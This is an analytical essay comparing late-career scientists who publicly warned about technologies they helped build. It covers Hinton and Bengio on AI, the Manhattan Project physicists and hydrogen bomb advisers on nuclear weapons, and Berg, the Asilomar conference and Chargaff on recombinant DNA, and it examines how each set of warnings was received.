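# Late-career scientists who warn about technologies they built

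## What counts as a late-career warning from a builder

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies today's AI systems, left Google at 75 so he could speak freely about the technology's dangers (Fortune, 2023). Other prominent people were already voicing worries about AI that spring, including Elon Musk, Noam Chomsky and the 99-year-old Henry Kissinger. But the Associated Press, in *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023), noted that concerns from within the research community were drawing particular attention.

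When Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024, Tirrell, in *With AI warning, Nobel winner joins ranks of laureates*, grouped him with earlier winners who had warned about their own work. The physicist Frédéric Joliot was 35 when he warned of explosive nuclear reactions in 1935. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, was 64 when he warned in 1945 that bacteria could become resistant to it. A list that mixes younger and older scientists can't show whether age has anything to do with such warnings, so the late-career pattern needs a definition first.

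### The three technologies

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms, uranium or plutonium. Each split releases neutrons that split more nuclei, and if enough material is close together, the chain reaction grows out of control in a tiny fraction of a second. Researchers in Berlin split the uranium atom in 1938. The United States tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945, dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later, and dropped another on Nagasaki three days after that. The American Museum of Natural History, in *The Manhattan Project*, estimates that 200,000 people had died in the two cities by the end of the year. Einstein (1939), in the *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, imagined a bomb, carried by boat, that could destroy a port. By November 1945, in an interview quoted by Today in Science History, he thought an atomic war might kill two thirds of the people on Earth,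 though he did not expect it to end civilization. Anyone who warned about the bomb after August 1945 was warning about a harm that had already happened, which is not true of the other two technologies.

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms and copying them in a living cell. One enzyme cuts the DNA at particular sequences and another joins the chosen pieces, usually into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium can take up and copy each time it divides. This became practical in the early 1970s, and scientists began to worry almost at once. The Spectator (1973) reported that scientists who had met in New Hampshire that year had written to the president of the US National Academy of Sciences to ask for a study committee and guidelines. They mainly feared an accident. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and an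 escaped strain might carry a toxin gene or part of a tumour virus into people. These dangers were hypothetical, but the Federation of American Scientists, which was founded by physicists and had spent thirty years on the consequences of splitting the atom, called the transplanting of genes "no less far-reaching" than that discovery (FAS, 1976).

Deep learning means training many-layered neural networks on data. A network consists of many simple arithmetic units joined by connections, and the strength of each connection is a number. During training, the network produces an answer, a procedure called backpropagation calculates how much each number contributed to the error, and the computer adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. The computer repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand, which is a good part of why people worry about controlling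 it. Hinton helped to popularize backpropagation in the 1980s, but the method took decades to produce major results. In 2012 he and two graduate students built a network that could identify objects in pictures. Confino (2024), in *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*, treats that network as the foundation of many current uses of the technology. ChatGPT brought the technology to the general public ten years later.

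Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning and the founder of the Montreal institute Mila, told WNYC Studios in 2023 that the technology could disrupt democracies in the short term and that people could lose control of it as research advanced. Loss of control is the usual route to what the field calls existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future.

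### The definition and its edges

A late-career warning from a builder meets three conditions. The speaker is at least 60 or has retired from their main post when the warning becomes public. The technology is based directly on the speaker's own research or engineering. The speaker says publicly that the technology may cause serious harm and that something should be done about it.

The definition includes an age condition because warning about a technology may carry less risk near the end of a career. A scientist with a pension and an established name has less to lose than an early-career insider, meaning a junior researcher or employee who still depends on the field or the company for work. During the recombinant DNA dispute, for example, a Harvard thesis adviser disowned a graduate student for getting involved, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Comparing the two groups requires an age cutoff.

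The age threshold of 60 is somewhat arbitrary, since nobody suddenly becomes free to speak at that age. The definition also covers people who retire earlier, but scientists often retire only partly. CNN reported that Hinton worked part-time during his decade at Google, and by the time he left he was also an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, meaning he had retired from the university but kept his title. He had turned 60 in 2007, so age doesn't produce a warning by itself, and something else must explain the timing of his.

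The builder condition separates Hinton from Kissinger. A builder has worked on the technology's internals and bears some responsibility for it, and both facts may affect how far an audience should believe the warning. The word "directly" is hard to apply because every technology depends on a long chain of earlier work. Einstein's equation E = mc² accounts for the energy an atomic bomb releases, but, as the American Museum of Natural History points out, it doesn't explain how to build one. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that made the bomb, employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak, and it would be odd to call most of them builders in any sense that bears on authority. One rough test is whether the engineers would have been stuck without the person's particular result or design, though there is still plenty of room to disagree about who passes.

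The third condition requires the statement to be public, name a serious harm, and ask for something. A private memo can't move public debate, and a warning that asks for nothing is only a forecast. Joliot's 1935 lecture barely qualifies, since he merely hoped that future investigators would take "the necessary precautions". Hinton didn't ask for much more at first. According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he told a conference in May 2023 that he wished he had a simple solution to push but had none, and that he wanted people to get together and think hard about whether one exists. The bar for a call to action has to be low enough to include this statement, because otherwise the definition would exclude the best-known example of the pattern.

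A reassurance is a public statement by an expert that a feared harm is unlikely or manageable. Builders issue reassurances as well as warnings, and some of those who do are as old and distinguished as the people who warn. Anyone who collects only the warnings will get a lopsided idea of what senior scientists think.

### Neighbours of the type

Hinton left Google in order to talk, but he was not a whistleblower, because he disclosed no hidden wrongdoing. DW quoted him as saying that Google had "acted very responsibly". The distinction affects how a listener should check his claim. A whistleblower usually alleges that something has happened, and documents or other witnesses can often settle whether it did. Leaked documents could not prove Hinton right, because he was making a judgment about the future of a technology whose basic methods were already public.

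Mid-career dissenters resemble late-career ones much more closely. Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, was 47 when he drafted a petition among Manhattan Project scientists to try to prevent the bomb's use against Japan. Neither President Truman nor the Secretary of War saw it before Hiroshima, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The best-known warning about recombinant DNA came from scientists at the height of their careers. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a July 1974 letter to the journal *Science*, had eleven signatories, including David Baltimore, Norton Zinder and the biochemist Paul Berg, then 48. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had done some of the first gene splicing and were both under 40, also signed.

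Szilard and Berg both built the technology they warned about, but they were too young to meet the definition. Szilard's petition also fails the publicity requirement because it was an internal document. Mid-career dissenters like these are the most useful comparison because they differ from late-career ones mainly in age. If builders in their forties warn as readily as builders in their seventies, and are right about as often, the "late-career" criterion adds little.

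Some senior critics are old and eminent enough but did not build the technology they criticize. George Wald, a Harvard biologist with a Nobel Prize for research on vision, was 69 when he published "The Case Against Genetic Engineering" in 1976. The article appeared with letters to the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which other leading biologists, including Lederberg (1976, *The Nobel Letters*), defended the research at Harvard. Wald may well have understood the biology better than nearly all his readers, but he had not worked on gene splicing himself, so he had no special knowledge from doing it and no stake in its reputation to give up.

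Regret is about what a person has already done, while a warning is about what may happen next, and either can occur without the other. According to a familiar story, which Confino repeats, Alfred Nobel was so distressed about his legacy as the inventor of dynamite that he endowed the prizes. If so, he felt regret but left no warning. Journalists tend to merge the two. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio complained that the BBC reported in a 2023 headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he says he never told anyone.

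### Four hard cases

Albert Einstein fits two parts of the definition poorly, "builder" and "warning". His 1939 letter to President Roosevelt was private and asked the government to speed up the experimental work. According to Discover's *Chain Reaction*, his only hands-on contribution was two days spent on a problem in separating isotopes. His public warnings after the war easily meet the criteria for age and publicity, but he had not built the bomb.

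Hyman Rickover, the engineer and admiral who built the US Navy's reactors, was 82 when he told Congress about his doubts about nuclear technology in 1982. He is a borderline case of a builder because he built reactors rather than weapons, although the Center for Maritime Strategy's *Reindustrializing America* describes his submarine propulsion as pivotal to the country's ability to deliver nuclear weapons.

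Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist at Columbia University, was 70 and retired when he attacked gene splicing in a letter to *Science* in 1976. He is also a borderline case of a builder. He did not work on splicing, but by 1949 he had shown that DNA contains matching amounts of adenine and thymine, and of guanine and cytosine, as Cohen and Lehman (2010) describe in *Erwin Chargaff*. The test is whether people who use the technology would be stuck without the scientist's contribution, and Chargaff meets it better than Einstein because gene splicers rely on the base pairing that those ratios pointed to.

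Yoshua Bengio is a borderline case only on the "late-career" criterion. In March 2023, when he was 59 and still scientific director of Mila, he joined the call for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, as Patriquin (2023) reported in *Yoshua Bengio signs open letter calling for a six-month halt*. He turned 60 a year later and continued to warn about AI, which is a decent reason not to apply the exact age cutoff too strictly.

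A claim about late-career builders needs support from the clear cases. It is weak if it holds only when Chargaff is included or only when Bengio is excluded.

Three questions remain. Why might career stage matter, when the technology is equally dangerous whoever describes it? How did colleagues, governments and the public receive these warnings? And does the prominence of a few elderly pioneers help or hinder people in thinking about the risks of AI?

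## How nuclear scientists warned and were received

Nuclear scientists began secretly warning officials about the bomb before it was finished. Most of these scientists were well under 60. Public warnings from elderly scientists who had helped build the bomb came later and reached people who already knew what the weapons could do.

### Bohr's approach to Roosevelt and Churchill

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist whose work on uranium fission helped open the way to the bomb, escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned about the Manhattan Project in England at the age of 58. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, recalled in The New York Review of Books that Bohr expected an arms race and was quite certain the alliance with the Soviet Union would not outlast the war. Bohr wanted Roosevelt, or somebody who could speak for him, to talk to Stalin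 early and in private about shared control of atomic energy. Beyond that, he wanted them to discuss what he called an open world, in which no country could hide preparations that threatened the others.

The timing of an offer to Stalin mattered most. He might take an offer made before the bomb existed as a sign of trust, but he would probably take the same offer as a threat once the Americans had a stockpile. Bohr wrote in March 1945 that delay could give the approach "the appearance of an attempt to coercion".

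Bohr got further than most scientists do. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, spoke to Roosevelt early in 1944 and brought back encouragement. Bohr's meeting with Churchill went badly, because Churchill and his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, bickered and Bohr could hardly talk. Roosevelt then saw Bohr in late August, and Bohr left very hopeful. Less than a month later the two leaders initialled a short note, *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944), named after the British code word for the project. In it they refused to tell the world about the bomb and ordered enquiries to ensure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

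Oppenheimer thought Roosevelt and Churchill had misunderstood, since Bohr had asked for a private talk with Stalin, not an announcement. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) supports him. In it, Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime weapons research, summarized Bohr's ideas as immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and British and American control after the war, which is close to the opposite of what Bohr wanted. Bush also recorded that Roosevelt was worried about security and asked whether the project's leaders trusted Bohr. Roosevelt may have changed his mind at Hyde Park, or he may only have been charming Bohr in August. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb*, Graham Farmelo, who wrote a book about Churchill and nuclear weapons, takes the harsher view that neither leader took Bohr's worries seriously.

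Bush and his deputy James Conant, the government's own scientific managers, made a similar case for international control to the Secretary of War in September 1944. Galison and Bernstein (1989) conclude in *In Any Light* that their advice failed just as Bohr's did. So Bohr's notoriously poor explanations are unlikely to be the whole reason he failed.

Bohr warned the public soon after Hiroshima, in *The Times* of London in August 1945 and in *Science* that October. He made his case at greater length, with passages from his wartime memoranda, in an open letter to the United Nations on 9 June 1950, when he was 64. He had urged American statesmen in 1946 and 1948 to propose full openness between countries, but "without raising the delicate matter publicly" (Bohr 1950, *Bohr Letter to UN*), and he kept that proposal out of public debate for about four years. The letter clearly meets the definition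 of a late-career warning from a builder, but it was badly timed. The Korean War began sixteen days later, and no government took up the proposal.

### Dissent inside the Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the project because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. In *Rotblat Account*, he described a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Bohr used to come to Rotblat's room in the mornings to hear the BBC news, and sometimes stayed to talk about the arms race he foresaw. In a 1989 interview (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*), Rotblat traced his sense of a scientist's personal responsibility to those talks.

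When it became clear late in 1944 that the Germans had given up on a bomb, Rotblat asked to leave. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with atomic secrets. Rotblat could disprove the details, and the officer conceded that the file was worthless, but still ordered him not to tell anyone why he was going. He sailed on Christmas Eve, aged 36. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his departure, though famous now, gave no warning at the time.

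Rotblat later asked colleagues why they had stayed. The reason they gave most often was scientific curiosity. Others wanted to finish the war with Japan first, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He was recalling these answers forty years later, so they show that the fear existed but not how common it was.

The Franck Report of June 1945 was a proper written argument, but it was secret. Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory wrote it for the committee advising the Secretary of War. Their chairman, James Franck, was 62, unusually old for a wartime critic. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) asked the government to show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations "on the desert or a barren island" before any use against Japan.

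The Franck Report argued that early use of the bomb against Japan would be a mistake whether or not countries could agree to control nuclear weapons. If they could agree, a surprise attack would destroy the trust that such an agreement needed. If they could not, an arms race would start as soon as the Americans revealed the bomb, so it made sense to wait and build up a longer lead. The report estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, expected it to take far longer. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

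The report came too late to have much chance. The Secretary's committee had concluded on 1 June that the military should use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning, and Franck's group formed only after hearing this, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). A panel of four senior project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, then reviewed the idea of a demonstration and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The panel also recommended telling the allies about the bomb beforehand, but the only result was that President Truman casually mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin at Potsdam in July. Military censors inked out parts of the report and changed "million" to "thousand" where it compared the bomb's power with a rocket's.

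Leo Szilard then wrote a petition whose early drafts opposed any use of the bomb. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use it unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Seventy people signed on 17 July, at least twenty of whom had "junior" or "research assistant" in their job titles. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) recounts that Groves insisted on official channels and then held the petition until August. An assistant to the Secretary of War then filed it as secret and did not pass it on.

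The signers' later careers are some of the best evidence in the nuclear case that professional standing matters. Groves looked for grounds to punish Szilard and found none, and Szilard's reputation protected him from much damage beyond a loss of influence. Few of the others continued in weapons research. Many couldn't get security clearance, although some had moral objections and wouldn't have wanted it. Two lists in the project's files sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the dates their jobs ended. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the documents, plausibly infers that officials used the lists for retaliation, but the lists don't prove it.

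Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist at Los Alamos, received the petition but did not circulate it. He later told an interviewer that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it and that he was ashamed of having given in. But in his July 1945 letter to Szilard, Teller wrote that he was not really convinced by Szilard's objections, and suggested that using the bomb in combat might even be the best way to make people understand it. Scientists' later accounts of their moral doubts in this period need to be checked against any surviving letters.

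### The hydrogen bomb report and the Oppenheimer hearing

By 1949 some of the bomb's builders had an official channel to the government through the General Advisory Committee. This panel of scientists and engineers, led by Oppenheimer, advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran American nuclear work. After the first Soviet test, the commission asked the panel about a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission bomb to heat forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse. The weapon's power has no natural limit, because designers can make the explosion bigger by adding more deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen.

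All eight members present at the General Advisory Committee's meeting advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, although they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. In the same report they recommended more work on smaller atomic bombs for the battlefield, so they were not against nuclear weapons as such. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally. The General Advisory Committee (1949) majority warned that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and said that existing atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but made renunciation depend on a similar Soviet pledge. They thought American instruments would probably detect a test if the Soviets cheated.

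The Atomic Energy Commission voted 3–2 against developing the hydrogen bomb. Supporters of the bomb then lobbied Truman. The military chiefs said it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have one. Senator Brien McMahon saw no moral difference between one huge explosion and many smaller ones that killed as many people. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. Meanwhile, Truman had barred his scientific advisers from speaking publicly. On 31 January 1950 he met a three-man committee for seven minutes and approved the programme.

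Some of the losing scientists blamed secrecy. Polling only partly supports them, since 73 per cent of Americans backed the hydrogen bomb and 18 per cent opposed it, but about half also said they would rather try for an agreement with the Soviets first. Fermi and Rabi had proposed roughly that, and Truman never made the offer. The advisers also weakened their own case. Their committee had endorsed slower work on the same weapon from early 1947 until September 1949, and Galison and Bernstein point out that its members never explained why they changed their minds.

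Historians and participants still disagree about whether the advice was good. Coffey argues in *Building the hydrogen bomb* that the objections would have made no difference even if Truman had accepted them, because the Soviets were already working on their own bomb and would have succeeded eventually. The physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, came to think the committee had been basically right, a view he set out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* after the government declassified the committee's report. The committee was too hopeful on one point. It doubted the Soviets would have a hydrogen bomb within ten years, but they tested a full one in 1955.

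Oppenheimer remembered that when his secretary read the 1949 report, she predicted it would get him into a lot of trouble. Physics Today's *Planning reactions to the Oppenheimer security clearance review* describes how the commission suspended his security clearance in December 1953 over 24 allegations. Many concerned his Communist associations before the war, but the list also included his advice on the hydrogen bomb. At the hearing in spring 1954, the commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, quoted the report to him. In the exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer had to concede that the majority had opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort. Teller testified that he would rather see the country's vital interests in hands he understood better and trusted more.

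The hearing board voted 2–1 against Oppenheimer and called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing" to raise doubts about his future role. The commission confirmed the result in June. Its majority formally based the decision on his character and associations, not his opinion. Henry Smyth, the only dissenting commissioner, found no sign that Oppenheimer had ever given away a secret. Newspapers overwhelmingly sided with the majority, according to *June 29, 1954*, a history page from the American Physical Society. In 2022, US energy secretary Granholm cancelled the ruling and called the process flawed (*Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision*).

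Scientists could conclude from Oppenheimer's hearing that confidential advice the government had asked for might be used against them years later. Oppenheimer complained at the hearing that politicians regarded scientific advisers as academics "pleading a special interest", according to Physics World's *What the movie Oppenheimer can teach today’s politicians about scientific advice*. He was 50 when he lost his clearance, and he never advised the government on nuclear weapons again. Rabi and Hans Bethe, who had both defended him, still went on to advise President Eisenhower, and Bethe helped to make the technical case for a ban on nuclear tests. Others stopped relying on private advice and addressed the public.

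### The late warnings

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, then 83, presented a manifesto to a crowded press conference in London. Albert Einstein had signed it in April, a week before he died at 76. The eleven signatories asked governments to admit publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes, and to settle their disputes by peaceful means. They warned that the alternative was "the risk of universal death". Russell sent copies to heads of government, and newspapers around the world covered it, but none of the nuclear powers changed its plans in response.

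The Russell-Einstein Manifesto was only partly a warning from people who had built the bomb. Most of its signatories were eminent and old, but only Rotblat, the youngest at 46, had worked at Los Alamos. Its authority came mainly from Nobel Prizes. The signatories also called on scientists to meet and assess the danger, which led to a conference in 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. It was the first of the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War in private. Rotblat ran the organization behind them for many years.

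On 28 January 1982, three days before he retired, Admiral Hyman Rickover told a congressional committee that he was "not proud" of his part in building the Navy's nuclear fleet, though he thought it had been necessary for the country's safety. He called nuclear-powered ships a necessary evil and said, "I would sink them all." He wanted an international meeting to outlaw nuclear weapons first and then reactors. This was startling coming from Rickover, and the New York Times printed long excerpts, but the Navy went on building nuclear submarines. Rickover had spent three decades winning money from Congress for his reactors, but he made this request when he had no time left to pursue it.

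Bethe led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. In 1950, at 43, he argued against the hydrogen bomb in *Scientific American*, and the Atomic Energy Commission destroyed 3,000 copies of the issue. He later worked on the weapon anyway. At the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima in 1995, when he was 89, he called on scientists in all countries to "cease and desist" from developing or making further nuclear weapons. He was appealing to the people governments needed to build new designs.

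That August, President Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on all nuclear test explosions, however small. A panel of scientists with access to classified data had just advised the government that it could keep its existing weapons reliable without testing, which answered the main technical objection to a ban. The announcement therefore can't simply be credited to Bethe, whose appeal was moral. The weapons laboratories kept their staff and moved much of their work to computer simulation.

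Rotblat shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash. Holdren's *Retrospective* quotes the citation, which honours their efforts "to diminish the part played by nuclear arms in international affairs". In his lecture that December, the 87-year-old Rotblat repeated Bethe's appeal and said that if all scientists heeded it, the arms race would truly be over. He suggested an ethical oath for scientists, like the one doctors take, and asked the nuclear powers to begin eliminating their weapons. They had been cutting their arsenals since the end of the Cold War, but none adopted elimination as a practical plan.

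### Two treaties and who deserves the credit

Admirers of Pugwash and the senior physicists around it often credit them with two treaties. The 1963 treaty banned American, British and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty strictly limited American and Soviet defences against incoming missiles.

The scientists' most concrete contribution to the test ban didn't make it into the treaty. The two sides had long disagreed about how to tell underground tests from earthquakes. In 1962 Soviet and American scientists at a Pugwash meeting proposed sealed automatic recording stations, which would reduce the need for foreign inspectors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept three stations and two or three inspections a year. Kennedy wanted more inspections, and the talks stalled. The 1963 treaty avoided the problem by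 leaving out underground tests.

The two leaders also had many other reasons to settle. Radioactive fallout from an American test in 1954 had poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and people in many countries were worried about fallout in their children's milk. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then frightened both governments. In *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), Lawrence Wittner gives the mass movement against testing much of the credit for the treaty. Scientists helped to start that movement by explaining fallout, so they had some influence on the treaty through it too, but most of them hadn't built the bomb and many were in mid-career.

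The case for the 1972 treaty is stronger. In March 1968 Bethe, then 61, and Richard Garwin, a weapons physicist in his late thirties, explained in *Scientific American* why missile defence would fail. In space, light decoys travel along the same path as heavy warheads, so an attacker can cheaply launch more targets than the defender can shoot at. Several prominent physicists took this argument to Congress. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over the proposed American system, and the vice president broke the tie in its favour.

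Soviet leaders at first rejected limits on missile defences, and Premier Alexei Kosygin thought the idea absurd when the Americans raised it in 1967. Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that Soviet scientists learned the case against missile defence partly from Western colleagues at Pugwash and similar meetings, and passed it on to officials at home. If he is right, the conferences mattered because some attendees could talk to their own governments afterwards. Cost and angry residents near the planned American missile sites also mattered, and Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, had come to doubt the system before the public argument began. It is hard to say more than that the scientists probably made the treaty more likely.

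### Access, press and policy

| Warning | Access to decision-makers | Press attention at the time | Policy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohr, 1944 | Met Roosevelt and Churchill | None, because of secrecy | No approach to Stalin |
| Franck Report, 1945 | Reached the government's advisers | None, because of secrecy | No demonstration of the bomb |
| Szilard petition, 1945 | Groves blocked it | None, because of secrecy | No change |
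| Advisory committee, 1949 | Official advisers; won over three of five commissioners | Leaks, then an order to stay silent | Truman overruled them |
| Russell–Einstein Manifesto, 1955 | Letters to heads of government | Worldwide | No direct change; led to Pugwash |
| Rickover, 1982 | A congressional hearing | Wide | No change |
| Bethe, 1995 | An open appeal to scientists | Some | Test ban policy, mainly for other reasons |
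| Rotblat, 1995 | A Nobel lecture | Worldwide | No direct change |

Most of the scientists with the best access to government couldn't speak in public, and most of those with the largest audiences were outside government by then. Neither access nor a large audience helped them much by itself. The physicists in the missile defence debate, by contrast, had government experience and were free to publish. They made an argument that senators could follow, and much of the Senate already agreed with them.

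Churchill's change of mind is a reason not to give too much weight to who delivers a warning. In 1944 he dismissed Niels Bohr, one of the greatest living physicists. Ten years later he read a report of a speech about the hydrogen bomb by Sterling Cole, an American congressman, and it alarmed him so much that he spent his last months in office trying to arrange a meeting with the Soviet and American leaders. By then the weapon existed and the Soviets were building it too, developments that Bohr could only predict.

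### Teller

Edward Teller was as much a builder as any of these scientists, but he spent most of his life arguing for more weapons. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it". He added that international control would be more stable once everyone knew how bad the danger was. This is a serious reply to Bohr and Franck, and the Soviet programme partly supports it. His engineering predictions were less reliable. At a conference in 1946 he predicted a working bomb within two years, which most attendees found incredible, according to Coffey. The United States first tested one in 1952, using an idea that Teller developed with Stanislaw Ulam. Teller later refused to share credit for it.

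Teller had less official access than Oppenheimer in the 1949 debate over the hydrogen bomb because he had no seat on the General Advisory Committee. He went instead to Senator McMahon, who already wanted the bomb. Rabi complained that the weapon's supporters had broken the rules by lobbying, though Oppenheimer was lobbying too. Oppenheimer lost his official access in 1954, and Teller's influence grew. In 1957 Teller and two colleagues reassured Eisenhower that further tests could produce "clean" bombs with almost no fallout, which made the president more hesitant about a test ban. Many physicists shunned Teller for years because he had testified against Oppenheimer, but he kept his influence in Washington.

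In 1963 Teller urged the Senate to reject the test ban treaty, but it approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. His most famous late success came in September 1982, when at 74 he met President Reagan at the White House and promoted research on new missile defences. The following March, Reagan announced a programme to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Historians disagree about how much Teller influenced the decision, because Reagan had been unhappy about the country's lack of defences since at least 1979 and his military chiefs had also encouraged him. Bethe, who had been Teller's boss at Los Alamos and was two years older, argued publicly that the missile shield would not work. The Pentagon closed the programme in 1993 without having deployed one.

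## How molecular biologists warned about recombinant DNA

Molecular biologists published their warnings about recombinant DNA in journals that anyone could read, which the wartime physicists could not do. The best-known older critics joined them a year or two later, but by then the original group was trying to reassure people.

### The letters of 1973 and 1974

In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, went to a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York and described the Berg group's plan to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor, told Berg he was worried about what would happen if the bacteria got into people. Berg was indignant, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history of the episode, but he backed away from that experiment.

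By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had made gene splicing so simple that, in Berg's words, it was "possible for anybody to do anything". At the New Hampshire meeting that June, a majority of those attending voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In the short, mild letter, Singer and Soll (1973), who had chaired the meeting, wrote that researchers might eventually create new kinds of viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature", but they asked for guidelines only "should that seem necessary".

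Scientists kept phoning Berg to ask for his materials for what he called "some kind of horror experiment". He asked whether they had thought about the dangers, and most had not. In April 1974 he gathered a small group at MIT to answer the Academy, and the meeting led to the July letter to *Science*.

In that letter, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment, a narrower pause than the moratorium on recombinant DNA that people often describe. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. For animal DNA in general, they asked only that researchers think carefully first. They also wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory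 committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

The signatories acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and they accepted that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. Baltimore put aside some of his work on polio. The request had no legal force and many scientists protested, yet the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as universally observed. None of the nuclear warnings got that kind of compliance. It helped that Berg needed to persuade fellow researchers, and that he was asking them to wait only months, until a meeting that had already been promised.

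### Asilomar and the federal guidelines

More than 140 scientists from 16 countries came to the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. They had almost no data and could not reach a decision. On the last night a group of lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable for an accident, which, Berg later said, "put the fear of God into the audience". The organizers stayed up writing a statement, and nearly everyone accepted it in the morning.

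Their principle was that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

| Level | Experiments it was meant for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess and expect to be very small | Ordinary rules of a clinical microbiology laboratory |
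| Low | New kinds of organism that probably behave much like the old ones | Limited access; safety cabinets for work that produces droplets |
| Moderate | A real chance of causing disease or ecological disruption | Air pressure that keeps microbes in; weakened bacteria |
| High | Possibly severe harm to workers or the public | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste; rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

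Physical barriers fail when somebody is careless, so the organizers also wanted "biological barriers", meaning bacteria and plasmids too delicate to survive outside a laboratory. They insisted that researchers test these barriers before relying on them. They also thought a few experiments, including work with genes from highly dangerous microbes, were too dangerous to do under any containment then available.

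The organizers admitted that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and they expected to revise the levels up or down. They also said future research might show many of the hazards to be less serious or less likely than they suspected. These caveats made it much easier for officials to loosen the rules later, since nobody had to renounce the original warning.

The NIH issued its guidelines, which built on the Asilomar scheme, on 23 June 1976. They bound only NIH-funded scientists, so private companies could ignore them. Singer called them "quite stringent" and pointed out that she had been among the first to call attention to the hazards.

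The Asilomar agenda covered accidents but not whether anybody should be redesigning living things at all, and the senior critics directly criticized this omission. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, say the omission was deliberate, partly because time was short and partly because human applications seemed too remote to discuss. Alex Capron, a law professor, told the meeting that scientists were "not competent" to weigh the risks and benefits on society's behalf.

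### Chargaff and the argument from irreversibility

In 1975, Erwin Chargaff mocked Asilomar as probably the first time in history that "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade". In *On the Dangers of Genetic Meddling*, a June 1976 letter to *Science*, he warned mainly about irreversibility. People can stop splitting atoms or using aerosols, he wrote, "but you cannot recall a new form of life." A chemical spill thins out, but an organism that survives reproduces, so a small escape could in principle matter as much as a large one. Khan (2008), in *then your eyes shall be opened, and ye shall be as gods*, quotes him calling genetic engineering "an irreversible attack on the biosphere".

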